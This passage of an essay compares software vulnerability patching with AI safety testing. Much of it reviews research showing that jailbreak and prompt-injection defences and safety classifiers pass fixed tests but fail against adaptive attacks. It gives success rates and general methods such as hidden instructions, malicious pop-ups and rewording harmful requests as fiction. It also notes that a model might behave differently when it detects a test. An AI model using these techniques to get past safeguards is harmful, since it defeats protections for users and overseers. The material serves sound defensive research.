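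Rescorla could not count undiscovered flaws, so he checked whether people found fewer each year in a given version of a program, as they should if the flaws were running out. He took 1,391 flaws from a US government database and looked closely at four programs: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant decline. He then grouped the flaws by the year in which they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean that patching had not measurably reduced the number of flaws left to find.

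That is weaker than evidence that the rate really was constant. Rescorla had only 39 flaws for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat, too few to reveal a gentle decline, and three of his four estimated trends did point downwards. He also fitted a curve to all the flaws together, which he knew would exaggerate any decline. In that model the chance that someone finds a given flaw within *t* months is

1 − *e*^(−*t*/48.6)

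Even on assumptions that favour patching, this means about 22% of the flaws would be gone after a year, and only half after 2.8 years.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter thought the database was too unreliable for this purpose because it often failed to record that older versions of a program had the same flaw. They instead studied a single operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers keep a public record of every code change, so they could trace each flaw to the version that introduced it. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws, 87 of which had been there from the start of the study. Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Using a model fitted to the data, they estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found by the end, which implies that the system started with about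 129 and still contained about 42.

So in OpenBSD, at least, there were few enough flaws that fixing them left noticeably fewer to find. But Ozment and Schechter had picked OpenBSD because its developers cared unusually about security, so if flaws weren't running out there, they probably weren't running out anywhere. A decline in such a favourable case does not show that ordinary software improves as well. They also had no measure of how hard people were looking. If half as many people had searched in the later years, reports might have halved with just as many flaws left. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing fixes for Mozilla's software moved in proportion to the number of fixes, which gives some reason for that worry.

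The two studies disagree more about whether there was a decline at all than about its speed. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of OpenBSD's original flaws, close to the 2.8 years that Rescorla's most generous model implies. Both periods are too long to reassure someone who has to run the software next month.

Programmers also keep adding flaws. Of the 140 flaws in OpenBSD, 53 came from code added or changed during the study. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added data on 1,630 Firefox flaws. Flaws per line of code fell over time in both, but new code was no less flawed than before. Recent versions may look better than they are, because half of the known Firefox flaws went unrepaired for more than ten months and half of those in OpenBSD for almost 16 months.

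The worked example also understates the benefit of patching by assuming that people find flaws at random. Google reported in 2023 that different people, including attackers and the researchers who report flaws for repair, were increasingly finding the same flaws. Such overlap would be rare if everyone drew at random from a pool of 10,000. Either the pool is smaller than that, or people who have read the same research are searching in the same places. In both cases, a patch is more likely to remove a flaw an attacker already has or is about to find. The benefit of patching therefore depends on the number of flaws attackers are likely to find, which can be much smaller than the total.

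### When AI does the searching

AI can change how many flaws can be found. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of organisations, mostly large technology companies, so that they could secure their own products first. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) puts the number in the tens of thousands.

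Finding so many flaws in software that experts had studied for years suggests that the full pool is large and that earlier searches reached only part of it. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, human experts can find only 1,000 of them, and defenders have patched 500 of those. An attacker who finds one of the 1,000 at random has a 50% chance of finding one that is already patched. If a new model then makes all 10,000 flaws findable, that chance falls to 5%. Past patching can therefore lose most of its value even though every patch still works.

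Defenders can use the same models, and Project Glasswing was meant to give them a head start. If they find and patch 8,000 of the 10,000 before attackers get a comparable model, the attackers will be worse off than before. The head start may have been short. Within weeks, Axios reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding flaws and writing attacks.

How much better the search for flaws has become is uncertain. In May, Insurance Journal described security specialists as calmer than governments about the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice. Project Glasswing cost more than $100 million, and a large increase in effort would turn up more flaws even with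 an older model. Ozment and Schechter likewise could not tell whether fewer reports meant fewer flaws or less searching.

A flaw that a model has found also remains exploitable until devices are patched. Early users told Axios that people had to direct the models and check what they reported. The software's maker then has to write a patch and get it onto people's devices, which can take longer than finding the flaw. In July 2022 a researcher reported a flaw in software for a graphics chip that many Android phones use. The chip's designer, ARM, released a repaired version in October, and in November Google caught attackers exploiting the flaw, but Android did not include the repair until April 2023. If AI finds flaws ten times as fast but phone makers distribute patches no faster, the main result will be more known flaws left unpatched on phones in use.

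### Removing a whole class of flaws

Defenders can make a whole class of flaws useless to attackers, which removes some of the need to count individual flaws. Browser makers have tried this by adding barriers around the parts of a browser that most often go wrong, so that attackers gain less from exploiting a flaw there. Zero-days in browsers fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022. Google attributes the fall partly to these barriers, but also says that attackers were moving to other parts of phones, such as the software that handles incoming messages, where an attack can work without the owner clicking on anything.

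Formal verification goes further by proving that a program always has a property the programmer has specified. The programmer writes a mathematical proof, and a computer checks it step by step. Testing every input is impractical even for small programs. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying a billion of them every second would take more than 580 years. A proof covers all of them, so its guarantee doesn't depend on future attacks resembling past ones.

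Such proofs have traditionally taken a great deal of labour, though. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

A proof only covers what its author stated. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input of up to a million characters does not cover longer inputs or other kinds of mistake. An email program with no memory errors can still send a confidential message to the wrong person if nobody thought to state that it shouldn't. But a reader can see exactly where a proof's guarantee stops, which is rarely possible with a list of failed attacks.

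### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

In all these cases the flaw has a location. A programmer who corrects a faulty check can point to the line, explain why it was wrong and search the rest of the code for the same mistake. A developer responding to a jailbreak has no such line to correct, because the jailbreak exploits how the model learned to respond to language, and that learning is spread across billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. The developer can instead train the model further or put a safety classifier in front of it.

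OpenBSD had perhaps 129 original flaws, and each patch left one fewer, but the number of sentences that might jailbreak a model has no practical limit. Blocking them one at a time is like removing 10 flaws from a pool far larger than 10,000. Only the attack families could be few enough to work through, and nobody has a way of listing them in advance. Formal verification is also hard to apply to models, because it needs a property with an exact meaning that a computer can check, such as "never writes outside its own memory", and "never gives dangerous advice" has no such meaning.

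David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made a related argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. He warns security staff against treating prompt injection as a new version of a problem they have already solved. SQL is a language that programs use to give instructions to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into an ordinary box on a web page, such as the one for a surname, and a badly written website passes it to the database, which carries it out. The remedy is to send the instruction and the surname separately, so that the database treats anything in that box as a surname. This works whatever the attacker types. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

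Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that data can be mistaken for instructions, but a language model has no separate channel for data. If a recruiter's AI system is told to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden the words "approve this candidate", the model receives the instruction and the CV as one run of text and predicts what should come next. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to ignore orders inside it, which makes attacks less likely to work but doesn't rule them out. David C therefore thinks it very possible that no one will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Like Ranum, he distrusts lists of bad things, since an attacker can rephrase a blocked sentence in infinitely many ways.

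His argument shows that today's models offer no guarantee against prompt injection. It does not establish how rare successful attacks could become, and researchers may yet design models that keep the two apart. For now, like Vassilev and colleagues, he wants developers to limit what a fooled model can do. One rule he recommends is that a model reading text from an outside party should have no more power than that party would. For instance, a model that reads a stranger's email should not be able to do anything its owner wouldn't let the stranger do.

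That rule helps much less with jailbreaks, which David C does not discuss. A jailbreak usually comes from the model's own user, who is entitled to give it instructions, so even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would let the request through. The harm may also lie in the answer itself, in which case removing a chatbot's access to email would not stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent.

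## What passing a test of known attacks proves

Without proofs, developers of AI models have to rely mainly on tests, and programmers have long known that tests establish less than they seem to. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that people can use testing to show that a program has bugs, "but never to show their absence". He warned that because nobody can try every input to even a simple multiplication circuit, whole classes of multiplications might go untested.

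The remark has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on it, points out that a test does rule out bugs for the inputs tried, and that some programs have few enough inputs to try them all. Neither exception helps much with a language model, which can receive a practically unlimited number of prompts. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work when tried again. A test can therefore support at most a claim about probability.

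### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a developer fixes a jailbreak and then tries 3,000 attacks on the repaired model, all of which fail. Let *p* be the chance that an attack of this sort succeeds. The chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* were 0.1%, a clean run of 3,000 would happen only about 5% of the time, and if *p* were higher, even less often. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is at most 0.1%. This method is called the rule of three because the limit is close to 3/*n* for any *n* above about 30. For the 500 blocked prompts in the first section, the limit would be 0.6%.

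Medical researchers apply the rule of three to side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a drug is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to AI tests, because a person or a program has to judge whether each answer was harmful. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, 3,000 apparent passes support an upper limit of 0.2% on the rate of harmful answers, rather than 0.1%.

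The rule also assumes that the test attacks are independent and come from the same source as future attacks. If the 3,000 prompts are 60 ideas, each reworded 50 times, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the developer has only 60 independent results and the limit rises to 5%. If the engineers used those prompts to build the fix, the rule doesn't apply. The model must also behave during the test as it would in use, and it may not if it detects the test.

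### What happens over many attempts

A success rate of 0.1% sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. The chance that at least one of *m* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (*p*), the chance of at least one success is 63% over 1,000 attempts and 95% over 3,000. So even after 3,000 failed attacks, the developer cannot rule out a rate at which the next 3,000 would almost certainly include a success. Whether one success matters depends on the harm. A chatbot that is rude to one person in a thousand is a nuisance, but a single working recipe for a nerve agent could be a disaster.

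The same average success rate can also reflect different risks. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt works once in a thousand tries, so an attacker only has to keep resending one. Or it could mean that one prompt in a thousand works every time. Resending a failed prompt is then useless, but whoever finds the working one can post it online for everyone else. Developers can make repeated attempts harder by suspending accounts, but this does little against a prompt that works the first time. If they suspend an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker who needs 1,000 attempts needs 100 accounts.

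### The limits of testing for rare failures

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots, when software began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long someone would have to test a program to justify claiming that it met this requirement.

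Suppose the program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about how reliable it was. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on a single machine. If we count attacks instead of hours, 3,000 failed attacks give even odds that the next 3,000 will all fail, but only a 0.3% chance that the next million will.

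An observer with good prior reasons to trust the program can conclude more, but the confidence then comes mostly from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. Passing the test will satisfy this observer only if they more or less believed the program had those odds already.

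A good track record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a method has worked in all *n* of its past uses, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that it works next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successful fixes out of eight, that chance is 90%, and that figure holds only if the ninth problem resembles the first eight.

Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns from repairing faults as they appear. In test data from one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Common faults show up first, so the ones that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

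A fault that appears by accident once in 5,000 years will trouble almost nobody. Its rarity is much less reassuring when people are looking for faults, because an attacker who finds it can trigger it every day.

Each repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to gain confidence that it hadn't was to run the altered program for a long time without trouble. A developer who retrains a model to stop one jailbreak, then reruns only that jailbreak, has good evidence about that jailbreak. But the developer ran thousands of other tests before the change, on a slightly different model, and those results may no longer hold.

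Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, correcting readers who took the 1993 paper to set a fixed number. They still stood by its basic message. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, they wrote, but had also given people more reason to worry about whether the test set-up was trustworthy. AI testers face a similar trade-off. They can easily have one model write a million attacks on another, but it is hard to know whether those attacks resemble the ones people will try.

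### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Developers can learn more from a test of a given size by measuring how close each attack came to working. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, even when the model would nearly always refuse. It then used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

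For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the most dangerous prompt works one time in 10^4 and the tenth most dangerous works one time in 10^6. The tenth most dangerous of 1,000 is roughly as bad as the worst you would expect among 100, so going from 100 prompts to 1,000 cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that this pattern continues, so the exponent falls to about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst prompt among 100,000 should then work about one time in 60, although no prompt in the original test worked more often than one time in 10,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten most dangerous prompts in each test.

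Researchers tested whether a small sample of prompts could forecast the risk across a much larger set. They used requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on only 900 were within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. That margin is wide, but a developer who knows that the risk is nearer one in 100 than one in a million can make a better decision about release.

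The paper treats forecasts that are too low as the most worrying errors, because they give developers a false sense of security. Its method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical model did so 72% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful phrase, which takes less computation than collecting many full answers. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

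This does much to solve the problem of scale but not the problem of change, because Jones and colleagues drew the small and large tests from the same source. They also assumed that attackers do not adapt, though they acknowledge that real attackers may.

For ordinary use, developers can come closer to meeting the first assumption by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to study how well developers can forecast a new model's misbehaviour. Such conversations are a reasonable guide to what most people will ask next, but not to how attackers will respond to a fix.

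### The family nobody tested

Attackers can also choose the method that works best. Suppose attacks from each of nine known families succeed 1% of the time, and attacks from a tenth family, which nobody has tested, succeed 60% of the time. A developer who tests the nine known families will correctly report a success rate of 1%, but an attacker who finds the tenth can use only that one.

More testing of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Raising the number of prompts from 9,000 to 90,000 makes the 1% estimate more precise, but the estimate still covers only nine families. Even a test that covered all ten equally would give an average of 6.9%. That average would be right for an attacker who picked a family at random, but an attacker who knows all ten has no reason to use the other nine.

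An average failure rate is the right figure when nobody is trying to cause the failures. If a model gives bad medical advice on one topic in ten, the average across topics roughly describes what its users experience, because their illnesses are unrelated to its weaknesses. An attacker can choose whatever works best, so for security the developer should report the success rate of each family of attacks separately and focus on the highest. This still leaves out any family that nobody has thought of.

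### Would a narrow fix have passed too?

In the first section, one fix removed the weakness behind the fiction jailbreak and another memorised 500 prompts, and both passed the same test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little such a pass is worth. Call a system *robust* if it resists attacks in general, and *narrow* if its developer has fixed it only against attack A. Then

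odds of robust to narrow after the test = odds before the test × (chance that a robust system passes ÷ chance that a narrow system passes)

If both systems would survive attack A 99% of the time, the ratio is 99/99, or 1, so a pass doesn't change the odds. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should still think so afterwards. Repeating attack A or running 500 close copies of it wouldn't change the odds either.

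Now suppose the testers try a fresh attack, which a robust system would survive 90% of the time and a narrow one 20% of the time. If the system survives, the odds that it is robust are multiplied by 4.5 (90/20). Someone who started at 50% should move to 82%, and a sceptic who started at 10% should move to 33%. If the system fails, the odds fall to an eighth of what they were (10/80), and someone who started at 50% should drop to 11%.

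A developer can therefore learn more from a single fresh attack than from thousands of old ones. Surviving a second fresh attack that works for an unrelated reason would multiply the odds by another 4.5, raising the probability from 82% to 95%. Surviving a second attack from the same family as the first would raise the odds much less, because a system that survived one would probably survive the other anyway.

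The figures of 90% and 20% are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones. But anyone who presents a passed test as evidence of general safety is assuming that a narrow fix would probably have failed it. The developer can often check that assumption by building a deliberately narrow fix and running the same test on it.

### How likely is the next attack to be new?

Nobody can list the families that remain unknown, but statisticians can estimate how often they will turn up. Suppose a developer has collected 200 reports of successful bypasses and sorted them into families, and 30 of the reports are the only example of their family. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report belongs to a new family is

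30 / 200 = 15%

The method works because a report picked at random from the 200 has a 15% chance of being one of the 30 whose families do not appear among the other 199. Compared with those 199, it would have counted as new. If the next report comes from the same source as the first 200, its chance of being new should be about the same. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to *STADS* (2018), a paper that applies it to software testing.

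With only 200 reports the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces a mathematical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the error for *N* independent reports is no more than

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *N*)

For 200 reports, the guaranteed limit on the error is about 36 percentage points, so the true figure could be as high as 51% without breaking the guarantee. For 20,000 reports, the limit is less than 4 points. The actual error will usually be smaller, because the guarantee has to hold however the reports are spread among families.

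The estimate also depends on how the developer collects and sorts the reports. If the developer pays only for the first report of each family, few people will send a second. Nearly every family will then appear only once, and the estimate will be close to 100% even if most attacks in the wild are copies. Sorting reports into narrower families also produces more families that appear only once.

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recommends the Good–Turing estimate for fuzzing, in which a program feeds software large numbers of automatically generated inputs. He had visited a company whose fuzzing tool helped to certify medical devices, and learned that its researchers decided when to stop testing mostly from experience. The estimate would give them a number on which to base that decision, but it would cover only flaws their tool could find. A tool that cannot simulate a low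 battery will never find a flaw that appears only when the battery is low, however long it runs. Böhme therefore describes the result as the risk from an attacker whose tools and resources are no better than the tester's.

A developer who recalculates the estimated chance of meeting a new kind of failure every day, and releases the system on the first day the estimate looks low enough, will tend to stop on a day when it is low by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) designed an upper limit that remains valid whenever the developer stops. On records of AI agents writing software, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of meeting a new kind of failure was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a modest claim, and these agents were doing ordinary work with nobody attacking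 them.

Their limit requires the test tasks to match real use, or to differ from it in a known way. They write that the problem would be "hopeless" if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, because past results would contain no information about future ones. Adaptive attackers are seldom that unpredictable, but they do make past results a less reliable guide.

In the example of the 200 reports, suppose the developer blocks every known family completely. If attackers carry on as before, about 15% of the attacks that used to work will still get through, so successful attacks will fall by about 85%. If blocked attackers switch to the families that still work, the fall could be much smaller. Either way, every successful attack will now come from a new family, so the 15% figure, a fair estimate before the fix, is out of date.

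### Doesn't every test go beyond its sample?

This reasoning may seem too broad. If passing a test of known attacks cannot support a claim about untested attacks, perhaps no test can support a claim about anything untested. Yet doctors prescribe drugs to people who were not in the trial, and engineers open a bridge after testing it with a few loads.

But doctors and engineers have particular reasons to expect the next case to resemble the last. Side effects and the causes of most air accidents don't change in response to the people studying them. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 39, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load. John Rushby, a computer scientist whom Böhme quotes, argued in the early 1990s that software lacks this smoothness, so a correct result for one input gives little reason to expect a correct result for a similar one. Böhme answers that modern statistical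 methods don't need smoothness. That answer works when testers draw their inputs the same way users do, but not when an attacker picks the one input that makes the software fail.

Certainty is too much to ask, because developers have to act on incomplete evidence. But they can often sample something more stable than the attacks themselves, such as the attackers. Suppose 30 skilled teams each spend a week trying to break a system, knowing how its defences work, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, no more than about 10% of similar teams would succeed in a week. This result allows for adaptation, because the teams were free to change their methods whenever something failed. It therefore supports an inference about attacks that nobody has yet written down, though it doesn't cover a much better team, or the same teams after someone publishes a new technique.

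### Holding families back, and searching for new ones

A developer can test how well a fix works against unfamiliar attacks by withholding whole families of known attacks from the engineers who build it. With ten families, the engineers might build the fix using nine, and someone else would test it on the tenth. Doing this ten times, with a new fix and a different withheld family each time, gives ten measurements of how well the engineers' method works against a family the fix wasn't built for. If the withheld attacks succeed 2% of the time in nine rounds and 60% in the other, the developer knows that the method can leave a serious gap.

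Holding back individual prompts is easier than holding back whole families of attacks, but it tests less. If the engineers see 400 fiction jailbreaks and the testers keep another 100, a pass shows that the fix works on fiction jailbreaks beyond those it was built on. It doesn't show whether the fix works on other families.

Each held-back family of attacks is a proper test only once. When the engineers see that the fix failed on it and adjust the fix, that family joins the known attacks. A later pass on it is weak evidence that the fix will stop new attacks, because the adjusted fix would probably pass either way. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new families, preferably from people who don't report to the engineers.

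Even a held-back family of attacks is already known to somebody, so testers also need to search, as an adaptive attacker would, for attacks designed to defeat the particular defence. Several AI defences have passed fixed tests and then failed against attackers who adapted. Jones and colleagues note that a search can mislead by turning up failures so rare that no user would ever meet them, or by missing common ones because the testers looked in the wrong place. Rare failures matter more for security than for accidents, because an attacker can look for them on purpose.

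How much a failed search proves depends on how good the search was. Suppose a strong search would break a narrow system 90% of the time and a robust one 30% of the time. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is robust rise sevenfold (70/10). If a weak search would break the narrow system 10% of the time and the robust one 3% of the time, finding nothing raises those odds by only 8% (97/90). Testers can get some idea of how strong a search is by planting ten weaknesses in a copy of the system and counting how many it finds, although a search that finds all ten may still miss a weakness nobody thought to plant.

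## AI defences that passed fixed tests and then failed

Since 2017 researchers have attacked dozens of AI defences whose designers had reported excellent test results, and most failed once the researchers adapted their attacks to each one. These experiments are the most direct evidence on Coverage and Stability because many test the same defence twice, first with attacks written without knowledge of it and then with attacks revised to beat it.

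### How the two kinds of test differ

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, define a fixed and an adaptive attacker who target web agents, AI systems that click and type on websites for a user. Both attackers control a pop-up on a page the agent will visit and know the user's task. The fixed attacker knows nothing about the defence and always shows the same pop-up. The adaptive attacker knows what the defence inspects and which rules it applies, and has up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up after seeing how the defence responded.

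Attackers can also have different degrees of access to the model, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three. With full access, an attacker can calculate which change to a prompt would help most. With partial access, the attacker sees the model's answers and the probabilities it assigned to them. With the least access, the attacker sees only the answers and has to guess what to change.

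The score also depends on what counts as success. Zhang and colleagues separately record whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it, and finishes what the attacker wanted, such as typing in a password. If 90 agents out of 100 reach the page but only 30 type in a password, a tester could correctly report an attack success rate of either 90% or 30%.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

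Researchers first learned from image-labelling programs how misleading fixed tests can be. These programs can mislabel an image after a change too small for a person to see. Many researchers proposed defences, and *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises what happened to them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting altered images by tailoring images to what each method measured. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one conference. Seven relied on obscuring the information that standard attack programs use to refine an altered image. This stalled those programs but left the weaknesses in place, and attacks designed for each defence succeeded. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences.

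Designers of those defences could run a strong attack themselves, because standard programs that needed little computing power found damaging images more reliably than any person could. Nasr and colleagues point out that automated attacks on language models are slower and need more computing power, and that skilled people routinely outperform them. A language model's defence can therefore survive an automated attack because the attack is weak. Many designers don't run automated attacks and instead reuse published lists of prompts that worked on earlier models.

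### Prompt injection

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences for AI agents that read outside material. Three scanned the material for hidden instructions. Four changed what the model read, for example by warning it about such instructions or rewording the material, and one retrained the model. In half of the 100 test cases, the hidden instructions told the agent to do something directly harmful, such as making a payment, and in the other half they told it to steal the user's data.

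Against an undefended agent built on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the original attacks worked 56% of the time. Retraining cut that to 12%. After Zhan and colleagues adapted the attacks, the success rate was above 50% against every defence they tried. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks but no more than 10% of the adapted ones.

Zhan and colleagues tested two small models and gave their attacker full access to the agent and the defence. Their main comparison also leaves out an undefended agent facing adapted attacks. If those attacks would have succeeded 90% of the time with no defence, a defence that held them to 55% still helped.

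Nasr and colleagues made that comparison and used stronger models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They trained one attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that came close to working. They also wrote a search program in which a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts, and ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defended agents for $20,000 in prizes.

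The twelve defences were of four types:

- **Instructions to the model.** Spotlighting marks parts of the text so that the model can tell trusted material from untrusted. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material. On a fixed test, attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search program raised that to more than 95% for both.
- **Retraining on known attacks.** MetaSecAlign went from 2% on a fixed test to 96% under the search program. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed every time.
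- **Detectors.** The search program beat Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and PIGuard 71% of the time.
- **Secret checks.** MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute task. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, they probably came from the outside material and not from the user. The attack success rate was 76% when the search program knew nothing about this check, and 95% when it did.

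Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows results for seven of the defences with two models from 2025, in 80 scenarios where an agent handled jobs such as email and travel bookings. The fixed test used one standard attack, while the search program could make up to 800 attempts at each scenario.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
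|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On the fixed test, attacks on GPT-5 Mini had a 0% success rate with every defence and with no defence at all. A company that added PromptGuard and ran this test could truthfully report that no attack had succeeded, but it would have got the same result without PromptGuard. Under adaptive attack, PromptGuard made no difference, while Spotlighting reduced the success rate from 75% to 47%. The company could not have learned from the fixed test which of the two was worth installing.

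Most of the attacks that worked were of known kinds. Every strategy that Nasr and colleagues noticed in the search program's attempts was already in the research literature or online. A defence can still fail against known attacks if its designers were wrong about why those attacks work. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request because its designers assumed that prompt injections work by distracting the model from it. But some injections present the attacker's task as a step towards fulfilling the request, and repeating the request does nothing to stop those.

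People did better than the search program. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. That comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of people had separate chances while the program ran only once, but the best individual who attempted all 29 still succeeded in 75%.

### Jailbreaks and web agents in 2026

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in defences against jailbreaks. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, they tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Against a fixed set of jailbreaks, the classifier reduced the attack success rate from about 26% to 8%. They then used two attack programs that revise their prompts after each refusal. The classifier reduced the success rate of one only from 98% to 97.9%, and of the other from 50% to 40%. A second defence, SafeHarbor,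 did slightly better, with attack success rates of 93% and 35%.

The choice of model mattered more than either defence. The program that beat DeepSeek V4 Flash 98% of the time beat Kimi K3, another Chinese model, only 19% of the time with no added defence. A developer who tests only the classifier could miss most of what determines the whole system's safety.

Le and colleagues also built a defence that held up much better. Whenever an attack succeeds, a judge model identifies what went wrong and writes a general rule, which the defended model can consult in later conversations. With this defence, the two programs succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Flash 18% and 8% of the time. The defence still fixes known attacks, but it continues to do so as the attacker adapts, and its rules are meant to cover more than the wording of one prompt. The result is promising, though the designers tested their own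 defence and both attack programs were older than it. An attacker who knew that the system learned from its failures might do better, for instance by saving the best attack for a request that mattered.

Defences for web agents did worse. Zhang and colleagues built 360 attack pages based on ten real websites, with routine-looking pop-ups whose buttons led to a harmful destination. They tested 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only a picture of the screen and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. On average, adaptive attacks achieved the attacker's final goal about 92% of the time against both kinds of agent, even with at most ten rounds of revision. Pages that had beaten one agent also worked on others without further changes, so an attacker could develop a page against one system and then use it on another.

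### What safety test sets measure

A fixed test can also mislead because its prompts are too easy to recognise. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests. Many of the requests contain words such as "steal", or phrases such as "without getting caught", that few people with something to hide would use. Golchin and Wetter used a language model to remove this wording from each request while keeping the request's purpose and details, then tested ten models on both versions.

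The rewriting raised the average attack success rate from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. On AdvBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 82.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.4% to 79.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Golchin and Wetter had designed the rewriting with AdvBench and HarmBench in mind, but it worked as well on a third collection, where the average rose from 3.5% to 88.1%.

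The rewriting removed alarming words, but it also moved real people and institutions into invented settings, such as the world of a game, and fiction is a well-known kind of jailbreak. The main results combine the two changes, so they can't show how much of the rise came from each. Testing a version that replaced the words but kept the real setting would help to separate the two effects.

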